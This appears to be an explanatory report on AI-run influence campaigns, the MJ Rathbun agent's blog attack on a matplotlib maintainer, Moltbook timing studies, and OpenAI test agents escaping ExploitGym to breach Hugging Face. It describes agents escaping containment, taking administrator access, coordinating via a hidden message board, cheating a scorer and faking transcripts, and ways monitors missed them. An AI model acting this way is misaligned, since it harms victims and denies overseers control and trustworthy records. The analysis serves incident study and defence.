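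Agents could make clusters of coordinated accounts harder to find by sharing different links, posting at different times and avoiding one another. But they have to promote the same thing to make it seem widely supported. If they converge on one politician or news story, investigators can check whether the accounts promoting it have similar creation dates or connections.

### The warning about AI swarms

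*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) argues that agents will overcome many of these limits. It defines a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards a common goal and adapt to how people respond. A swarm could join many communities, try out different messages and make a fringe opinion look popular. It could also fill the web with text that future models learn from.

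The paper proposes that platforms monitor continuously for swarms, submit to audits and run simulated attacks before elections. Users could install "AI shields" that warn them about suspicious accounts. AI companies would test how persuasive their models are and watermark their output. Stronger proof of origin would make it harder to pose as many people. An AI Influence Observatory would collect evidence across platforms and countries.

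Monitoring and shared evidence seem the most useful of these, because they don't depend on the attacker's cooperation. Watermarks do little against operators who run open-weight models, as IntelEye did. Requiring proof that an account belongs to a real person would make large networks more expensive to run, but operators could pay people to lend their identities, and dissidents may have good reason not to identify themselves.

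*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) describes a simulated social network of up to 100,000 agents that records which agents saw each message and how their beliefs changed. Schroeder argues that nobody can identify disinformation campaigns run by language models from isolated messages, which is also a reason to look at coordination. The agents' beliefs are numbers in a program, so the simulation is much better for testing detection than for predicting how real voters would react.

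The warning is mostly about the future. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), a later paper about Africa, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. Meta likewise says it has not yet seen attackers use agents extensively at scale.

### How much effect the campaigns have had

Most of the operations exposed by AI companies reached few people. Anthropic rated seven of the nine in its September report at Category Three or lower. Another, in the Central African Republic, reached Category Four because a radio station broadcast its material every day, so the audience came from the station rather than the AI. A Russian network built around a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute spent about $6,400 on Facebook and Instagram advertising, but Meta counted about 200 followers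 on each platform.

Better writing doesn't guarantee an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. Not all propagandists use AI to post more. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* finds that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X roughly halved their posting between 2024 and 2026, and reports no widespread use of agents to create accounts.

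The fake research centre in Latin America is an important exception, which OpenAI put in Category Five, the highest rating it had given to an operation it disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny. But people did much of the work that made the centre convincing, so the case is better evidence that influence operations can spread widely than that AI is the reason they do.

The Breakout Scale also measures how far material spreads, not whether it changes anyone's mind. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but notes that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain. A campaign could fail to persuade anyone and still do harm, for example by harassing a journalist or making people doubt that their opponents are real.

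The larger uncertainty is how many networks remain undiscovered. AI companies often catch operations that have not yet built an audience, which makes the exposed ones look weak. Investigators can estimate the total number of networks by comparing two lists compiled separately. If one list has 20 networks, another has 30, and ten are on both, the estimated total would be about 20 × 30 / 10 = 60. The lists cover 40 different networks, so about 20 would remain undiscovered.

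That calculation assumes that the investigators search independently and that every network is equally easy to find. But both investigators are more likely to find careless operators, and they also exchange tips. Meta, for instance, found the Burke Institute network after OpenAI shared information about it. Each of these puts more networks on both lists, which makes the estimate too low.

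## Telling an AI agent's own posts from posts a human prompted

People who run influence networks try to hide that software controls their accounts, but in two cases from early 2026, the accounts openly belonged to AI agents. The dispute was over whether a person had told the agents what to post. Evidence that a model wrote the posts does not help settle the dispute, because a model would have written them either way.

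### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to the code in response to a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). Shambaugh rejected the change. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he explains that matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new contributions, and that the task was meant to give beginners practice.

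The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word post on its blog, dated 11 February, that attacked Shambaugh. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it. The agent later published an apology.

A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the times of the agent's activity from GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack about eight hours into this period.

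Nobody could have kept this up by hand, so the activity times are strong evidence that an agent was running. They are much weaker evidence about who wanted the attack, because an operator could have typed an order in a few seconds without leaving a gap in the agent's activity. The time of day didn't help either. Shambaugh thinks the daily pattern mostly showed when Americans were online, since much of the activity was in response to other people.

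### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack and called the project a social experiment. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator said the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined. The operator said they mostly sent short messages, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and did not order the attack or read it before publication.

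Between the two denials, the operator contradicted this by writing, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The context suggests that they left out a "not". The operator also said they responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally. But in an earlier comment, the agent had quoted different guidance, including an instruction not to "waste tokens arguing". Either the operator's account is incomplete or the agent's is wrong. The agent's comment isn't a reliable record, because it also named the agent as its own operator.

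The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's personality and standing instructions. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to back down when it was right, to support free speech, to "call things out" and not to be an asshole. It did not mention attacking critics.

Both the owner and the agent can edit this file, and OpenClaw's default version invites the agent to change it. Some lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a person wrote them, while others read like a model's writing. The operator said they didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. If the agent added those lines, the operator didn't choose its combative personality, though they did leave it running unsupervised.

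### Three explanations

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives them odds of 75%, 20% and 5%:

| Evidence | Agent acted without an order (75%) | Operator ordered or approved the attack (20%) | A person only pretended to be an agent (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of regular activity | Expected | Expected | Very unlikely |
| Long posts, published quickly, with invented facts and typical AI phrasing | Expected | Expected | Possible with a chatbot |
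| Combative instruction file | Helps explain the attack | Would make an order easier to carry out | The operator would have had to invent it |
| Apology and no further attacks | Fits | Fits a change of mind better than trolling | Fits a change of mind |
| Six-day delay and anonymity | Fits embarrassment | Fits avoiding blame | Fits avoiding blame |

Most of this evidence makes it very unlikely that no agent was involved, but it fits an attack the operator ordered about as well as one the agent started on its own. The case against an order rests mainly on the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive. Shambaugh argues that nobody had much reason to expect the post to go viral, but someone annoyed about the rejection could have wanted it published anyway. One reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that the operator had been playing a character through the agent and took the rejection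 personally. Odds of 75 to 20 are reasonable as a personal judgement, but the public evidence can't establish them.

Better evidence of whether the operator ordered the attack probably existed. Gruber and Hilgert's work on OpenClaw suggests that the operator's machine may have held a record of any such instruction. Shambaugh has no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub. The operator said they had switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. But the company whose model wrote the attack would have received the text that prompted it, and could check that text for an instruction if it kept its logs.

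To support the 5% explanation, Shambaugh says a Tsinghua University study estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people posing as bots, but the study measured something else.

### Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site, similar to Reddit, that opened in late January 2026 and admits only AI agents. More than 150,000 registered within three days. Most of the site's agents run on OpenClaw. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". The agents' posts about being conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and replacing humanity spread widely on other platforms, where many people took them as spontaneous AI behaviour.

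Reasons to doubt this soon emerged. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone, which let people post as any agent. About 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

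Li, of Tsinghua, tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour by looking at the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, called its heartbeat, and Moltbook's instructions at first set a minimum of four hours between visits. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals. If its owner tells it to post something right away, the intervals become less regular.

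Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Dividing by the average lets agents on different schedules be compared. Here are two invented agents:

| Agent | Gaps between posts (hours) | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4, 3, 5, 4, 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
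| Bursts | 1, 1, 16, 1, 1 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |

For the second agent, four gaps are 3 hours below the average and one is 12 hours above it. The squares of these differences add up to 180 and average 36, so the standard deviation is 6 hours. Dividing that by the average gap of 4 hours gives 1.5.

Li labels agents with a coefficient below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced, and treats those in between as ambiguous. The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days, but Li calculated the coefficient from posts alone and only for the 9,838 agents with at least five posts. Of these agents, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous.

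The 54.8% is therefore a share of the agents that Li could classify, not of the site's activity. It amounts to 5,387 agents, less than a tenth of those in the data. "Human-influenced" means only that an agent's timing was irregular. It would include a real agent whose owner sometimes suggested a topic, which is very different from a person posing as a bot.

### The shutdown test

Li had no posts of known origin, so the main check used a shutdown after the security breach. When Moltbook came back, every agent needed new login details from its owner. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human influence returned first, which would support the labels.

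This check has serious problems. Li says the shutdown lasted about 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. Li's data also include comments from 2 February, in the middle of both periods, so the site may not have been offline throughout either. The "overall" figure of 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% in the main results. Elsewhere, Li attributes a high share of regular agents after the restart to scheduled agents resuming before people did, which contradicts the conclusion drawn from this check.

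The shutdown may also have caused the irregular timing that Li observed. Adding one 44-hour gap to the regular agent in the table raises its coefficient from 0.16 to 1.40. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, except during the 44-hour shutdown, would score 1.02 and count as human-influenced. Li removed gaps of less than a second but describes no correction for the shutdown. Accounts that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it could therefore look irregular without any human prompting.

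Two other checks found no link between timing and other signs of human influence. Agents with irregular timing were no more likely than those with regular timing to post promotional or forced-sounding text, and similar kinds of X accounts owned both groups. Li argues that these signs measure different aspects of human involvement, which is possible, but the labels still lack independent support. Li also acknowledges working under extreme time pressure, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

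### Where the viral ideas came from

Li traced six popular themes to the first account that used related keywords, and classified none of these accounts as autonomous. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency had irregular timing. The first account to post anti-human manifestos scored 0.88, in the ambiguous range, but Li also attributes the manifestos to people because such posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after the shutdown.

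A topic's fall in popularity is weak evidence that humans prompted the posts about it, because fads fade anyway. Posts about "my human" became almost four times rarer, a steeper fall than for posts about consciousness or Crustafarianism. Yet Li attributes the "my human" theme to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

Being the first account to use a keyword is also weak evidence of having inspired the thousands of later posts, because some keywords, such as "existence" for consciousness, are common words. Even if the first post did inspire the others, an irregular rhythm across all of an account's posts doesn't show that a person prompted that one.

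*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes an account called Dominus that used the site's seventh post, on 28 January, to wonder whether it was conscious. The same night, the account posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after another comment. Nobody could type that fast, so software was posting at least some of its text. The subject may still have come from its owner, or from OpenClaw's default files, which describe each agent as "becoming someone". An agent can therefore discuss consciousness without having chosen the topic itself or been directly asked to by its owner.

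### Irregular agents and regular people

Lewis accepts that very regular posting can show that an account is automated, but argues that irregular posting doesn't show that a human prompted the posts. An agent may wake early because another account mentions it, wait because it has reached a usage limit, or stop because its owner closes the laptop it runs on. It may also check the site and decide not to post.

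Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined 100 of the most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them, although their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, which Li left out because agents often post them in response to others, so they don't directly test Li's labels. But they show that obviously automated accounts can have very irregular timing.

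Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that on 5 February, during Li's study, Moltbook changed how often it instructed agents to visit, from every four hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that posted on time for two days on each schedule would have a coefficient of 1.24 and count as human-influenced.

Restarts can also change an agent's posting rhythm without anybody choosing what it posts. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes how researchers ran their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes. When sessions hit technical limits, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

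Regular timing can also be misleading, because an owner can write an order into the settings once and have the agent carry it out every four hours. The agent would then post regularly even if its owner had chosen every subject. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners' files can determine an agent's beliefs, its topics and when it posts. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which applies the timing method to online markets, more cautiously treats regularity as evidence of "automation-consistent behavior".

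The result also depends on how regularity is measured. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, used a test based on medians, which a few long gaps hardly affect. About 79% of the agents that had passed their other filters counted as regular. But the invented agent that posts in bursts would also pass, because four of its five gaps are identical. So could an agent whose posts are prompted at even intervals by a person who stops only to sleep.

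Estimates of human involvement therefore vary enormously. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applies Li's threshold to another sample and also tries a combination of four timing signs. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) bases its estimate on posting patterns and what profiles disclose. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counts "puppets", meaning fake accounts under common control:

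| Study | What counted as a sign | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Coefficient above 1.0 | 54.8% |
| *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* | Coefficient above 1.0 | 20.1% |
| *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* | At least three of four timing signs | 8.8% |
| *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* | Posting patterns and disclosures | 15–20% |
| *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* | Volume, rapid bursts, repeated text or synchronised posting | 66.1% |

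The percentages needn't match because the samples differ, but the studies' interpretations of the signs also conflict. Most of the "puppets" were flagged for posting several times within seconds, on the grounds that an agent under a person's direction couldn't do this. Lewis uses similar bursts to argue that no person was acting as puppeteer. Both could be right about the speed, because one person can set up a script that controls many accounts.

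The time of day when an agent posts is no more reliable. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that the 20 most active agents were all busier at some hours than others. Their owners' habits could explain this, but so could scheduled jobs or, as in MJ Rathbun's case, the habits of whoever the agent was answering.

A better test would use agents whose histories are known. Researchers could run a few hundred, prompt some of them at random times, interrupt others with outages and put standing instructions in the settings of the rest. They could then measure how often each method was wrong.

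### Asking the agent

Agents can also be wrong about how much control their owners have. Lai and colleagues had Moltbook owners relay questions about this to their agents. One agent replied that it could not post without its owner's approval and that this approval made its agency possible. The owner said there was no approval step and that the agent posted automatically every three hours. An investigator who believed the agent would have held the owner responsible for approving posts the owner might never have read.

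Another agent said that its owner set the strategy of promoting a project without appearing to, while the agent chose every phrase and reply. If that is accurate, labeling each post as either the agent's or the owner's would be misleading, because both shaped it. Moltbook doesn't record whether owners draft or edit posts, so its public data can't confirm the agent's account.

### Reasons to claim or deny autonomy

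Operators' own statements about whether they prompted a post need as much caution, because operators often benefit from one answer. On Moltbook, a strange post attracted far more attention if people believed that an AI had thought of it, and Li reports that a related cryptocurrency rose by 1,800%. A person could therefore profit by passing as an autonomous agent, or by telling an agent what to write and presenting the result as spontaneous. *When Agents Talk* also describes people bypassing Moltbook's checks on who could post to run spam campaigns.

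When an agent causes harm, claiming it acted autonomously can help its operator avoid blame. MJ Rathbun's operator would have had good reason to say that nobody ordered the attack, whether or not that was true. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, though Shambaugh thinks the creator was probably an unrelated opportunist.

Other operators have reason to deny that an agent acted on its own. A marketer may want automated comments to pass for a person's, and a company might rather blame a careless employee than admit it couldn't control its agent.

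An operator's admissions are therefore usually more informative than their denials. MJ Rathbun's operator admitted to telling the agent to answer people without asking first, which is easier to believe because it made the operator look negligent. The admission supports the claim that they supervised the agent loosely, but they could still have given it an order on the night of the attack. They could have supported their denial much better by publishing the session logs. That they didn't is only weak evidence against them, because the logs might also have revealed who they were.

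## The Hugging Face intrusion: an attack nobody ordered

In the MJ Rathbun case, the claim that nobody ordered the attack rests mainly on an anonymous operator's word. The evidence is much better for a far more serious attack in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could tell that an agent was responsible, but not whose it was. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own. Its records included their instructions and much of their written reasoning.

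### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. It says the attacker used a malicious dataset to get into the servers that process users' data, collected passwords and access keys, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The company said an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. The company thought the system was built on a harness for security research, but didn't know which model it used.

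The disclosure describes the evidence for an agent only briefly. The attacker took many thousands of actions across a large number of temporary computing environments, and its command-and-control channel moved itself between public web services. Ordinary software could do all of this, as botnets show.

The speed of the attack doesn't settle whether an AI carried it out either. Hugging Face eventually counted about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, or one every 11 seconds on the busiest day. A large team working in shifts could match that pace, and a script could go much faster.

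The attacker's behaviour is better evidence. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces parts of the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Most of the attacker's actions failed, but it kept trying other routes, changed channels when one stopped working and came back to earlier leads. Each temporary environment started empty, so it had to keep rebuilding its tools. A simple script wouldn't adapt like this, and few human teams would follow up so many dead ends. An AI agent is therefore the most likely explanation, although Hugging Face apparently never saw the model's prompts.

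Hugging Face also used AI to detect the attack. A language model sorts the company's security alerts to separate real threats from daily noise, and it revealed the intrusion by connecting several signals. But Hugging Face did not detect the attack until the week of 13 July, after the busiest day, Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security systems had picked up signs during the attack, but that the alerts did not get a high enough priority. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

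### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

The attackers had taken over a machine outside Hugging Face's network and used it as a base. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's explanation of how it worked out what they had done:

1. While shutting the attackers out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from the outside machine.
2. It matched the entries in those logs to individual commands, then compared the commands with its own servers' records.
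3. It used an AI model to decode most of the attackers' programs and messages, which they had split up and encrypted.
4. It grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters and arranged them in a timeline from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Comparing the two sets of records was especially valuable because the logs from the outside machine showed what the attackers had attempted, and Hugging Face's own records showed what had worked. In the Thai finance ministry case, Hunt.io and Diachenko had only the attacker's files, so they could not make this comparison.

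According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the passwords and keys that Hugging Face found once it had reproduced the attackers' encoding method and decoded the logs. A company that relied on the simple search might leave the other three-quarters in use.

The total of 17,600 actions is probably too low, because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs. About 44% of the counted actions took place on 11 July, the day the attackers first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers.

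Hugging Face says AI allowed it to do in hours what would normally take days. A model can make mistakes in this kind of work, but many are easy to catch. For example, investigators can check a decoded password against the real one. A model's account of why an attacker did something is much harder to check.

### Why commercial models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and says their safeguards treated analysing an attack the same as launching one.

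Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model used in the ToxNetV2 botnet. It ran the model on its own servers, which also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials within the company.

The providers' caution is understandable, since Aur0ra's operators and others had got help by posing as security testers. A provider that accepted Hugging Face's unverified claim to be investigating an attack would have to accept the same claim from a criminal. Providers could avoid this by checking security teams' identities in advance and giving those teams wider access.

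Hugging Face says it isn't arguing against safeguards. It recommends that defenders choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. This is good advice for a company with Hugging Face's hardware and expertise, but a school or a dental clinic would probably have to rely on an outside security firm.

### Warnings at OpenAI

The attack came from a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for the test to see what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way out of their test environment.

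There had been signs of trouble for weeks. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three that people at the company noticed:

- **Late May:** A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents in separate environments left notes for one another. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** A security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
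- **4–5 July:** The agents overloaded an internal server until it failed. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it, took it offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the message board.

Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had set up another message board.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 July did not know about the message board or its significance. It also says other responders had identified the board eight days earlier, so the company already had the information it needed to look more closely.

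Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* suggests the biggest lesson is that companies can see little of what agents do. This is only partly true of OpenAI, because it kept extensive records of the agents' actions and reasoning, although its automated monitors weren't checking the reasoning in these tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, although OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. Another alert might not have been enough, since staff had investigated the one on 27 June and let the test continue. A new OpenAI rule addresses this problem more directly by requiring staff who receive one of the most serious alerts to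 pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### How the two companies matched their evidence

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It apparently didn't yet suspect its own models. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) lists this contact under 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

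Two days later, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's own systems. Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI found that agents had been using an account on another company's storage service as a staging area for tools and stolen data.

The account also contained credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked two in response to the attack. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same staging account and the network name of an internal OpenAI server.

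| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | – |
| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to ExploitGym but let it continue | – |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server | – |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | – |
| 9 July | – | First action in the reconstructed timeline |
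| 11 July | – | Agents first run commands on production servers |
| 13 July | – | Security team cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | – | Announces an attack by an unidentified agent |
| 17 July | Asks whether the attack affected its data | – |
| 19 July | Receives a new alert and begins stopping ExploitGym | – |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials and asks for their revocation | Replies that it has already revoked two |
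| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | – |
| 27 July | – | Publishes its detailed timeline |
| 26 August | Publishes its technical report | – |

No single match would have been conclusive. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could have found them too. The password for the staging account had also leaked. The server name was harder to explain as a coincidence, but it could have meant that the same attacker had also broken into OpenAI. Together, the matches and OpenAI's records of its agents attacking Hugging Face left little doubt.

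The two companies' timelines still don't fully agree. According to noze, Hugging Face's timeline shows the agents running commands with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI's technical report says agents first ran code there at 08:30. OpenAI's records may be missing some activity, or the companies may have dated different events. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the developer's logs as a complete record of what its agents did.

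The match also depended on luck. OpenAI made it because agents set off an alert in its own systems six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face might have had an answer sooner through the kind of log search that could have helped Bitdefender, but only if the search covered AI companies' internal tests as well as their customers' accounts.

### What only the developer's records could show

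In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face considered two possible explanations for the model. The attacker might have bypassed a commercial model's safeguards, as many criminals have, or might have been using an open-weight model without any. Both explanations were wrong, and Hugging Face didn't mention the possibility that a developer was testing its own model with reduced safeguards.

Most people would have assumed somebody had ordered the attack. The intruders had stolen credentials and private source code and tried to keep their access, as spies or a ransomware group might. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the day OpenAI found the connection, refers to "the attacker's agents".

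A few clues pointed to the real explanation. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. breached.company (2026) adds that the agents sent potentially damaging commands to cloud services only in a test mode, which checks whether a command would work but doesn't carry it out. These clues suggest somebody interested in AI tests who wasn't trying to destroy anything, but they would also fit a person who wanted to steal the answers or a careful intruder preparing for a later attack.

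OpenAI's records were much more informative because they included the instructions people had given the agents. Hugging Face couldn't supply that information, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. People had assigned each agent a program to attack and one particular flaw to use, but they hadn't told any agent to attack Hugging Face.

Like MJ Rathbun's operator, OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that nobody had wanted the attack, but it let outside researchers read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' work, which the operator did not do.

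If the agents had been running an open-weight model on private servers, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible. A developer that has the records might also refuse to share them. Schneier argues that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The victim's evidence could have looked identical, and it would have been very hard to convince the public that nobody intended the attack.

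### How many agents took part

The outside review came from METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

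About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

Hugging Face's timeline had described a single autonomous agent driven by several models. Hundreds of agents that share tools, stolen passwords and an outside base can easily look like one attacker to the victim, and counting the attacker's actions doesn't show how many agents took them.

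An investigator who had only the message board as evidence could also have mistaken the agents for a gang of human criminals with a clear chain of command. Agents gave each other assignments and deadlines, asked each other to wait, and vetoed each other's plans. One of them handed out hundreds of tasks. OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face, then went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

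### What the agents were trying to do

When OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, it said the models had gone to "extreme lengths" to obtain a test solution, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. Hugging Face likewise concluded that the models were trying to steal the answers. But Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents seemed to focus more on how OpenAI would score the test than on the answers.

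To complete an ExploitGym task, an agent had to submit a secret string called a flag, which it was supposed to get by breaking into the assigned program. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had also read the published paper about ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to read the transcript of their work as well and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw.

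Many agents couldn't use the intended flaw. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face partly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents were trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

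The agents' motives are less certain than their actions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classified the scorer as the main interest of about 60% and solutions or transcripts as the main interest of about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily show what caused its actions. It is therefore safer to say that the agents wanted to cheat on a test than to describe their motives more precisely.

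### Limits of the outside review

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI for the review. OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions with them and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators took no payment and say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. To check whether their transcripts were complete, they chose 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity.

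The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits on AI agents to search and summarise it. They found the agents often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception by the agents but couldn't rule it out. They also warn that the summaries may make the attackers look better coordinated and more impressive than they were.

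The attackers had also tampered with their own records, faking results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those reviewed. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But Wijk and colleagues found false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues explain the difference.

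The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, apparently meant for the automated scorer and not for human readers, so they cast little doubt on who attacked Hugging Face. But they weaken the assumption that a developer's logs are a neutral record of what its agents did. This is another reason Hugging Face's own records are valuable, since an agent's changes to its transcript at OpenAI wouldn't affect them.

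METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of the most serious incidents of this kind. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model that did most of the hacking, and their review did not cover how its behaviour arose in training.

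### Rogue AI or a failure of containment

People who agree on the facts disagree about what to call the incident. A Constellation Research story said OpenAI's models "went rogue", while Willison calls the incident an "accidental attack". OpenAI blames both the models' behaviour and its own missing safeguards. It calls the incident a "warning shot", as does Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra adds that it might be the last warning shot we get.

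The intrusion can reasonably be called a failure of containment. OpenAI gave models a hacking test with reduced safeguards, included tasks that may have been impossible, and then resumed testing after agents had taken over one of its servers. breached.company argues that the lasting lessons are old ones about shared passwords and excessive access rights. Hugging Face says that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses.

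OpenAI's later experiments support this view. OpenAI found that the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Even that might not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent found the first working Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the others.

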